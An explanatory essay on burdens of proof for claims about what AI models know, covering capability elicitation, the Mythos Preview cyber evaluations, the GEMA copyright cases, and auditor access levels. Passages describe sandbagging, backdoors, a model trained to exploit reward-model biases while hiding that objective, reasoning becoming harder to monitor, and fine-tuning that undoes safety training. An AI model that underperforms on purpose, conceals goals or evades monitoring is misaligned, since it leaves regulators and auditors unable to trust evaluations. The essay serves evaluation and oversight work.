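# Who bears the burden of demonstrating what an AI model knows

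## What it means to show what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that a company trains on very large amounts of text, and often on code, images or sound. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts that material well. Programmers do not write the model's abilities in one by one, and they cannot list them by reading the weights. Claims about what a model can do, what it contains and what went into its training therefore need evidence. Regulators, courts and competitors now contest such claims.

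Developers also don't know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes testing does not settle the matter, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's abilities before training it "a fun guessing game". More recently, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, turned out to be unusually good at attacking computer systems, although Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

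These disputes involve three kinds of party. The developer is the company that trained the model and controls its weights, training data and records. An auditor is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews evidence about it, with access granted by agreement or by law. An outside party has only what the public has. Outside parties usually include independent researchers, as well as rights holders and litigants before the other side discloses anything.

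### Three disputes

Mythos Preview is one model claimed to be dangerous. Anthropic withheld it from general release and offered it to a consortium of technology companies called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, as a primary reason for withholding it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) audited the model. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

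Fort, whose company sells a competing security product, then questioned how special this was in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took software flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the overflow in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a flagship result. Fort concedes that his test does not show that small models could find and exploit such a flaw unaided. Because they were given the right function, the models did not have to search for it through hundreds of thousands of files. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later weighed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. The size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear, because Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on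 the search.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song, were enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the lyrics. The judgment was not final when Meese wrote.

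A developer makes a claim of safe removal when it asserts that a model no longer holds something dangerous or unlawful. No court seems to have tried a pure case of such a claim, but the same Munich court came close in July 2026, when it ruled on GEMA's suit against Suno, the maker of a music generator. Suno pointed to safeguards against infringing output. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), GEMA replied that Suno had not yet installed them when the suit began, and that they would only stop the system from repeating songs, leaving the memorised songs in the model. This matters because the order against OpenAI forbids reproduction both in outputs and in the model itself, and an output filter would seem to address only the outputs.

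### Three senses of "knowing"

These disputes use "know" in different senses. In the danger claim, it means that the model can perform a task. In the copyright claim, it means that the model can state a fact or reproduce a text. In the removal claim, the worry is that the model holds information that ordinary questions do not bring out.

A model can have the first kind of knowledge without the second. For example, it may be able to break into a network but unable to recite any particular document about networks. The reverse also happens. Information that a model holds but does not express is harder to define, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful attempt. To measure knowledge of a fact, it pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and scores every answer using information from the model. The model's degree of knowledge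 is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with 1 meaning perfect knowledge.

The scores can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, or internal, using the activity inside the network. The researchers read this activity with a simple classifier trained on other questions. Knowledge is hidden if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does, by a margin large enough to rule out noise. Three small open models all showed such a gap on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

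This result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers supplied the right answer in those cases, so the classifier only had to recognise it, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than recalling it. Their definition also compares the internal score with the best of all possible external scores, but they tried only three, and a fourth might close part of the gap. Still, the result shows that a model's failure to give an answer under heavy questioning is weak evidence that the information is gone.

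All three senses differ from a claim about what was in the training data. In both Munich cases, the use of the songs in training was undisputed. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the parties agreed on this but disagreed about whether it amounted to copying. Suno likewise argued that its weights contained learned patterns and no copies of particular works. So a work can be in the training data while its presence in the model remains open. A model's abilities also don't establish what it was trained on, since Mythos Preview acquired security skills without security training. An outside party must therefore prove training use separately, for instance by membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the data.

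### Ability as the best score

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A model's score on a task varies a great deal with it, so a definition of ability has to say which score counts. The working definition here is the best one. Let E be the set of all elicitation methods and let s(e) be the model's long-run score on the task under method e. Then

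ability = max s(e), taken over every e in E.

A tester can try only some of the methods in E, and the best score from those cannot be higher than the best score from all of E. The best measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability, ignoring the noise in a small number of runs.

The same step orders the parties. Everything that an outside party can do to a model through its public interface, the developer can do as well, and the developer can also retrain the model or switch off its safeguards. An auditor usually stands somewhere between them. If all three are equally skilled and work equally hard, this gives

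outside party's best score ≤ auditor's best score ≤ developer's best score ≤ ability.

The condition about skill and effort matters. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a set of memory flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. A clever outside party can still beat a careless developer, in which case the outside party's figure is the better lower bound, but it cannot beat a developer who tries the same things and more.

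A score is hard to interpret without its method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration, and cites work by the evaluation group METR in which elicitation made more difference than the change from one model version to the next. The method also includes the token budget (tokens are the small chunks of text that models process). In its simulated attacks, AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

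How wide E should be depends on the worry. If the worry is misuse, E only needs to cover the methods an attacker could use. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), follows this approach. It lists fine-tuning, optimised prompts, tools and groups of cooperating agents, and scales the effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. If the worry is that a model will act harmfully on its own, testers can't limit E to what an attacker could do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would then have to get close to the model's true maximum, and they see no current way to justify a claim to have done so.

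### Why one success outweighs many failures

Under this definition, a single real success proves that a model has an ability, because it demonstrates a method that gets the model to do the task. Even a thousand failures show only that the methods tried did not work, since the model's best performance may come from a method nobody has tried.

Users noticed early that a model can fail a question because of the prompt, even when it is able to answer it. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes an informal experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense a question about how a computer hard drive works. The author saw that every example question in the prompt beginning with "how" was nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer.

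AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at such attacks, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By June, Epoch AI reported that AISI had seen Mythos Preview complete Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The change may owe more to the model version than to better elicitation, because two versions were in circulation and some early tests had used the weaker one. Still, anyone who had taken the first result as proof that the model lacked the ability would have been wrong about the model Anthropic's partners were using.

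Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a related result about the distinctions a model can draw. An agent that can tell two inputs apart can respond as though it could not, but an agent that cannot tell them apart cannot fake the difference. A model that can draw every distinction its tester draws, and knows which ones those are, can therefore appear to draw fewer than it does. Behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but not a maximum. The theorem shows that such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is possible, not that any existing model does it. Anyone who claims from behaviour alone that a model lacks some knowledge still has to assume that the model is not sandbagging.

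A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and a 90% chance that the tests would reveal it if it did. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability drops to about 9%. If the tests would reveal the ability only half the time, the probability drops to 33%. But this detection rate is hard to estimate, because Barnett and Thiergart find no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough. Repeating the same set-up helps less than it seems to, since the failures may share a cause.

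Successes need checking as well, because a program that calls all code faulty will flag every real flaw. After a reader raised this point, Fort reran his test on the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Of the six models whose results he lists, only one correctly passed the repaired code in all three runs. Three wrongly flagged it every time, so those models' earlier successes were weaker evidence of what they knew than they had appeared to be.

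A model can also produce a match by chance, and more attempts make this more likely. GEMA's staff entered identical prompts into Suno's generator between 4 and 176 times per song and submitted the output that showed the infringement most plainly. The best-score definition allows this as long as chance cannot explain the match, and the court held that it could not. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the judges relied on the length and complexity of the matching passages, and predicts that the treatment of the repeated prompts will be a focus on appeal.

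### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Because absence is so hard to prove, it matters a good deal who has to prove what. The legal terms for this also apply to disputes outside court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the burden of proof as assigning responsibility for raising issues, producing evidence and persuading whoever decides the facts. Lawyers call the second duty the burden of production and the third the burden of persuasion.

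The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a claim to be considered at all. For example, a government that wants to restrict a model because users can get round its safeguards might have to present a record of someone doing so. A similar issue arose in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had provided "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow way round the safeguards. The department relaxed the controls about two weeks later, after what Fortune (2026) describes as joint work with the company.

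The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unconvinced. If tests leave a regulator unsure whether a model can plan a cyberattack, the developer loses if it had to show that the model is safe, but wins if the regulator had to show that the model is dangerous.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. A court might accept that a model contains a song if the evidence makes this more likely than not, while a safety regulator might require near certainty that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

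A presumption is a conclusion that a decision-maker accepts until someone produces evidence against it. If a model recites a long lyric word for word, a court could presume that the model has memorised it, and leave the developer to show that the system looked it up on the web.

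## Deciding who must prove a claim

Lawyers agree that no single principle settles who should have to prove what, according to US Supreme Court Justice Stevens in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about schooling for a disabled child. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018) lists policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities as the main considerations. In disputes about AI models, these become four rules, which often place the burden on different parties.

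### Four rules

Usually, whoever makes a claim has to prove it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains why this rule suits ordinary lawsuits. Most people comply with the law, so wrongdoing is fairly rare, and both sides can usually get the facts at about the same cost. But the law can change who counts as the claimant, even when the facts about a model are the same. A regulator that wants to pull a model from the market has to prove that it is dangerous. If the law instead requires a permit before release, the developer is asking for permission and has to show that the model is safe.

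An exception covers facts that only the other side knows. In *United States v. Denver & Rio Grande* (1903), a railway company had cut timber, which it could lawfully do to build or repair its line. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it difficult, if not impossible, for the government to show that the timber had *not* been used for the railway, while the company could easily show that it had. Under this exception, a court takes a negative claim as true until the party with special knowledge of the facts disproves it.

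The exception is narrower than it sounds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's education plan for their child. The Court considered the knowledge rule their most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already let parents examine the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation, which gave them a realistic chance of proving their case. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that school districts have the "bigger guns" in such disputes (Education Week, 2005) and that most parents lack the knowledge to mount an effective case.

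For AI, the majority's reasoning matters more than the result. The parents didn't need the exception because they had access to the relevant information. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book usually has no right to inspect the training data before she sues, so the court's reason for leaving the burden where it was doesn't apply to her. A legislature that doesn't want to shift the burden could give her access to the data instead.

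Hay and Spier treat the question as one of cost. In their model both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other side never bothers to present anything. A court that wants to spend as little as possible on evidence should therefore put the burden on the claimant if

(chance the claim is true) × (claimant's cost of proving it) < (chance it is false) × (opponent's cost of disproving it)

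and on the opponent otherwise. This cost rule explains why someone sued over a debt has to prove that he has already paid it, since producing a receipt is easy. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the novel was in the training data. The author would have to spend $500,000 on experts to prove it, and the developer could search its records for $20,000. The expected cost is $100,000 with the burden on the author and $16,000 with the burden on the developer, so the developer should bear it.

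For claims about dangerous abilities, the cost rule can put the burden on the regulator. If a model has the ability, a regulator with access to it needs only one successful demonstration, while a developer whose model lacks the ability needs a long series of tests and may still convince nobody. If the demonstration costs $50,000 and a convincing case for absence costs $5 million, the rule leaves the burden on the regulator unless the chance of the ability is above 99%. That seems an odd way to run a safety policy, and it follows from counting only the cost of the evidence and assuming that the evidence, once somebody presents it, settles the matter.

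Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, instead weighs the harm that mistakes cause. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one, not just whether illness is more than 50% likely. Similarly, Kaplow points out that a driving examiner should require more certainty before licensing someone to carry hazardous cargo than before licensing an ordinary driver. Under this error rule, the party whose mistaken victory would do more damage has to prove its case.

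### Where the rules conflict

The table applies the four rules to three claims, each with the party that makes it.

| Who has to prove it? | Regulator: "This model can break into networks" | Author: "You trained on my book" | Developer: "We removed the dangerous knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party making the claim | Regulator | Author | Developer |
| The party with peculiar knowledge | Developer, though it may not know either | Developer | Developer, though it may not know either |
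| The party with cheaper evidence | Regulator, if it has access, since one success is enough | Developer, from its records | The challenger, since recovering the knowledge once is enough |
| The party whose mistaken victory costs more | Developer, if the possible harm is large | Neither, in an ordinary civil suit | Developer, if the knowledge is dangerous enough |

The rules don't agree on any of the three claims, but part of the conflict disappears if the decision-maker separates the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. Hay and Spier's cost rule concerns production. Kaplow's analysis concerns how strong the evidence has to be, which Hay and Spier show is logically a separate choice. A regulator could therefore have to produce some sign of danger before the developer takes on the burden of persuasion. US courts do something similar in discrimination cases, where employees first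 show that their employer treated them differently from comparable colleagues, and the employer then has to produce evidence of another reason.

The knowledge rule has a harder conflict with incentives. Sanchirico (2008) argues in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden on the *other* party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. Hay and Spier's model offers one possible explanation. If developers have to prove that they used only licensed data, honest developers pay for the proof, which reduces what they gain from being honest. They avoid that expense if the accuser has to prove infringement. But this works only if accusers can catch dishonest developers, and an outside party with no access to the training data often can't.

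Kaplow also distinguishes permits from penalties. A penalty concerns past conduct, so the required strength of evidence matters for its effect on behaviour. A weak requirement deters harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones. If rights holders could win on thin evidence, developers might avoid data they are entitled to use. A rule that works for deciding whether to release a model may therefore be wrong for a copyright case.

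### The default when there is no evidence

If the tests are inconclusive, the choice of who bears the burden decides the outcome. Statisticians make the same choice when they pick a null hypothesis, the position they keep unless the data count strongly against it. In *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur equate the null hypothesis with a legal presumption. An auditor can presume compliance or non-compliance, and should abandon that presumption only with enough evidence.

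For example, suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous help in at most 1% of attempts, and an auditor gets none in 100 independent attempts. If the auditor presumes the model is compliant, it passes, because the results give no reason to change that presumption. If the auditor presumes it is non-compliant, it fails on the same data, because a model with a rate just above 1% would still produce 100 clean attempts about 37% of the time. With the usual 5% tolerance for error, the model would need 299 clean attempts to pass.

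A regulator can choose the starting position by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, H the harm from wrongly clearing it and D the loss from wrongly holding it back. Clearing the model has an expected cost of pH, since the harm arises only if the ability is there. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, since this is a mistake only if the ability is absent. The regulator should hold the model back when

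pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + H).

This is a simple form of Kaplow's analysis of permits, with H as the harm minus any benefits the dangerous model would have brought. If H is 100 and D is 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, so the developer has to show with about 91% confidence that the ability is absent. A regulator who is only 90% sure that the model is harmless should still hold it back. Other values of H and D give very different thresholds.

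| Harm from wrongly clearing (H) | Loss from wrongly holding back (D) | Hold back if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 91% |

Only the ratio of H to D matters, so high stakes are no reason for caution if they are equally high on both sides. Kaplow makes the same point about criminal trials. The "more likely than not" standard is the special case in which the two mistakes are equally bad. In the bottom row, the regulator has to be 91% sure of the danger before it intervenes, which in effect moves the burden of persuasion to the regulator.

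With no evidence about a particular model, the regulator can start from how often similar models have had the ability, rather than assume p is 50%. If one in 50 small models could do the task, p for a new small model is 2%, and with H = 100 and D = 10 it may go ahead untested. If one in three of the largest models could do it, the regulator should hold back a new large model until its developer provides evidence that it can't.

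The threshold also determines how good the developer's tests have to be. Tests that would catch the ability 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, are just good enough for a model that starts with a 50% chance of having it. If that chance starts at 20%, the tests need to catch the ability only 60% of the time, and if it starts at 90%, about 99% of the time. These figures assume that a model without the ability never succeeds on the tests by luck.

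The formula's weak point is its inputs. People who disagree about AI risk may differ on H by a factor of a thousand, and the formula can't resolve that, though using it makes them identify which number they disagree about. It also treats the decision as final, when a regulator can often hold a model back for a month while someone tests it. D is small for a month's delay, so a small p can justify it, provided that the tests happen and the hold then ends.

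### When silence counts as evidence

A developer may publish its test results even if it has no duty to prove anything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sceptical audience can sometimes get an informed party to reveal everything it knows.

Suppose ten developers have each tested a model and know its danger score, from 1 for the safest to 10 for the most dangerous. They can prove their scores without expense or effort, or stay silent, but they can't lie, and each wants its model to look safe. If everyone stays silent, the audience assumes the average, 5.5. Developers with scores from 1 to 5 then do better by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent rises to 8, so the developers with a 6 and a 7 publish too. That raises the average to 9, so the developer with an 8 publishes, and then the one with a 9. Only the developer with a 10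 has nothing to gain from publishing, and the audience can correctly infer its score from its silence.

In Hay and Spier's courtroom version, both sides have conclusive evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, and the court knows this. If the defendant expects to lose unless someone presents the tape, and still doesn't present it, the court can conclude that it shows him at fault. This holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%. But if both sides had expected the claimant to lose without evidence, the defendant would have stayed silent whatever the tape showed, so the court could not infer fault from his silence.

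The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this result breaks down if the audience can't tell whether evidence exists. If the example also includes ten developers that have run no tests, with models that are just as dangerous on average, silence no longer always means that a developer is withholding a bad result. The tested developers with scores from 7 to 10 can then stay silent, and the audience has to treat all 14 silent developers as having an average score of about 6.4. The more developers skip testing, the more those with bad results gain by staying silent. Outsiders usually face this problem with AI companies, because they can't distinguish a company that never looked for an ability from one that found it and published nothing.

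The effect is similar when proving a score has drawbacks of its own. If those drawbacks are as bad for each of the ten tested developers as looking 2 points more dangerous, the developers with scores from 7 to 10 may all stay silent. The audience then assumes that each silent developer has their average score, 8.5. The developer with a 7 would gain only 1.5 points by proving its score, which is less than the 2-point drawback, so it may stay silent even if it is willing to be honest.

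The most serious failure for AI is that a developer can choose not to test. It may avoid testing because a bad result could come out in a lawsuit or oblige it to add safeguards under its own policy. A lenient default gives it another reason. If the regulator allows release whenever it thinks the chance of danger is below 9%, a model it puts at 5% goes ahead untested, and a test could only lose the developer the permission it already has. Sceptical readers can't fix this by themselves, so somebody has to require the tests and check that they took place.

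### The case for putting the burden on developers

Many evaluations presume that a model is safe unless an outside team finds signs of danger. But a weak test of a dangerous model can produce the same report as a good test of a safe one. If the developer has to persuade the regulator that the model is safe, weak tests count against the developer, who is best placed to improve them. Supporters of this arrangement often compare it with drug approval, where the manufacturer has to provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it.

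Barnett and Thiergart turn this into a specific proposal. The developer would list the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify each one. It would have to argue, for instance, that it had considered every relevant route to harm. If an evaluation used a proxy in place of the dangerous task, the developer would have to show that a model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task. For future models, it would have to show that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

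For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold with very high probability, but they say many of them currently can't be justified well. A regulator who applied their proposal strictly would have to halt some development because the science of evaluation was immature, even if no test had found anything wrong.

A burden of persuasion need not require certainty, though critics say that this one amounts to a ban because nobody can prove an absence. With a threshold of 9%, the developer has to bring the chance of danger below 9%. Besides citing failed tests, it might point to how it trained the model, or limit who can use it. This works reasonably well for misuse. For models that might act harmfully on their own, developers can't yet justify a claim of full elicitation, so the critics are largely right that the burden amounts to a ban. Whether that makes the burden wrong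 depends on H. Someone who believes the harm could be catastrophic may accept a temporary ban as the correct result.

Delay can also do harm. People criticize drug regulators both for approving harmful drugs and for keeping good ones from patients, and an AI regulator would probably face both complaints. The formula already includes the loss from delay as D, so this objection concerns the size of D, not who should bear the burden. Competition is a harder objection to answer, because if a careful developer waits while a careless one releases a similar model, much of the harm happens anyway. If rivals would cause half of it, holding the model back prevents only 50 of the 100 units of harm, and the threshold rises from 9% to 17%. If rivals would cause 90% of the harm, the threshold rises to 50%. A burden on developers is therefore much easier to defend when it covers all the developers who could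 build such a model.

Large firms can also afford proof more easily than small ones. A safety case that costs $5 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Kaplow notes that application costs keep out anyone whose expected benefit is too small to cover them, whether or not their project is harmful. A regulator can reduce the problem by exempting models whose initial chance of being dangerous is below the threshold, which would spare most small models. This would not help a small company with a very capable model, but exempting that company would be hard to justify because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on the size of the firm that trained it.

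The remaining objection is that developers will produce biased evidence. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent tests has a 60% chance of revealing the danger. There is a 92% chance that at least one test misses it, so a developer free to choose which test to publish will nearly always have one that found nothing. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that when one side presents evidence selectively, the other side supplies the rest. An outside party can't do that without access. But producing the evidence doesn't entitle the developer to judge it. Barnett and Thiergart give that job to third-party experts, who would need to know about every test the developer ran.

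### Splitting the burden by claim

All of this assumes that the developer could supply the evidence if it had to. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that no single actor observes the whole chain from a test result to its consequences in use. A developer may show that a model scores well on legal questions, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in a sample of memos. Even if both findings are sound, together they may not show that the model is safe for legal work, because the firm may be using a different version of the model, with a search tool attached, on questions unlike those in the test.

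Each party can supply different evidence. The developer knows which version it tested, what questions and settings it used, and how the model did on each item. The deployer, the organization that uses the model, knows what its staff ask for, how they review the answers, and whether mistakes reach a client. Independent evaluators can test both the model and its use, but they can't tell from a product's name what went into the model or how a particular firm uses it.

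Whoever makes a claim about an AI tool or its use should have to prove it. If a developer advertises a legal research tool as free of invented citations, the developer should have to prove that. Reynolds cites an evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools that vendors had advertised as hallucination-free. If a law firm claims that its review procedure catches the remaining errors, the firm should have to prove that, because the developer has never seen the procedure. The firm also needs the developer to tell it when the model changes so that it can keep its evidence up to date, and the developer needs the firm to report failures that the developer's own tests missed.

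When the burden is split, each party can evade it by saying that the missing evidence was someone else's job. To prevent this, Reynolds proposes naming, for every assumption, the observation that would test it and the party able to make that observation. If nobody can make it, the claim stays unsupported and the permission has to be narrower. For example, a law firm that can't find out whether its supplier has changed the model should not rely on last year's test of it.

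## Working out what each party can see

A party can prove only what it can observe. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but normally only the developer can read the network's internal activity or search the training data. Several forms of access fall between these two, and each allows new tests.

Researchers usually sort access into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

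Researchers use these labels differently, though. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples the tester chooses, as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mostly counts it as grey-box. Stating exactly what a tester could do is more informative than using a label.

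### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, either a chatbot or an API, which lets programs send queries to the model. An outside party can use it to run sets of questions, write hostile prompts by hand, and try prompts that worked against an open model. This can be enough to prove that a model has an ability or contains a text, as GEMA showed with its nine songs. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a public model's safeguards can hide its abilities, and that query limits can leave the results statistically weak. The tests also come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

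Results from an API may not hold for the chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the APIs' settings could not reproduce the chatbots' behaviour. Other software between the model and the chat window routes the question, looks up documents, personalises the response and edits it. If a chatbot's answers change overnight, an outside party can't tell whether the developer replaced the model or rewrote its instructions.

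The next kind of access is to a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without refusal training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions or answers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows. An auditor with a helpful-only version can test ability directly. If she can also switch the classifiers on and off, she can measure how much of the product's safety depends on them.

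Token probabilities are the third step. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If she can see the token probabilities and knows what wording to look for, she can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

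The fourth step is access to the raw text of the reasoning that many models write before they answer. It can help an auditor tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from real inability. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only a model's actions or final answers did much worse than monitors that saw its reasoning. In some examples from one small model, a planted cue's influence on the answer was explicit in the reasoning but missing from the final answer.

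This step is becoming less reliable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's own report that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models and can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. They want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, so that someone can check whether the model still needs to reason in writing. Outsiders also need the raw reasoning to reproduce a developer's monitoring scores.

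Fine-tuning, the fifth step, lets an auditor look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor testing a claim that knowledge was safely removed can use the same method, but she also needs to try it on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model learns just as fast from the same examples, the fine-tuning has probably taught the knowledge rather than recovered it.

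At the sixth step, the auditor has access to the weights and internal activity. She can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and use this to construct attacks instead of searching for them by trial and error. She can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activity as input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. If a probe could not predict from the model's activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since a better probe might find the signal.

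The last step is access to training data and records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can search the data for a copyrighted novel, check whether test questions leaked into it, or read the results of the developer's internal tests. None of this requires access to the model itself, so a party could have this access without any of the earlier steps. For example, a court could give a novelist the right to search the training data without letting her see the model's weights.

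### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these forms of access into three levels, each of which also covers information about the model and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, earlier training versions and the option to switch off classifiers | Minimal, such as the standing instructions and the topics excluded from training | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
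| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Substantial, such as detailed methods for internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds full internal activity, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

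An outside party has less access than even AL1, which includes several things the public cannot get. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that leading developers could already offer AL2. They knew of no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

The levels provide a common vocabulary, but they are less helpful for deciding what access a particular claim needs. Charnock and colleagues derived them partly from what companies had already offered and partly from the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. They warn that one form of access can't always replace another. Even with the full training data, an auditor who can only query a model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor. Time matters too, because evaluators who have three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

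### What extra access reveals

The hidden-knowledge experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows what a tester can learn at different levels of access. The experiment sampled 1,000 answers to each question, which an outside party could also do with enough queries. Calculating the three external scores requires token probabilities. These scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. The true-or-false score was the best of the three in every setting, and the 40% gap is the probe's average lead over it.

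One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%, so someone who only read its answers would probably conclude that it did not know. The researchers paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of the whole answer, in five by the true-or-false score, and in all eight by the probe. Yet the model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

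Users gain less from hidden knowledge than the gap suggests. Using the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21% to 24%, because the probe can't pick an answer that the model never produces. Internal access therefore matters more for a claim that a model no longer *holds* a fact than for a claim that users can't get at it. The three models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

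A hidden objective is harder to find than a hidden fact, partly because the auditor doesn't know what to ask. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access and no training data.

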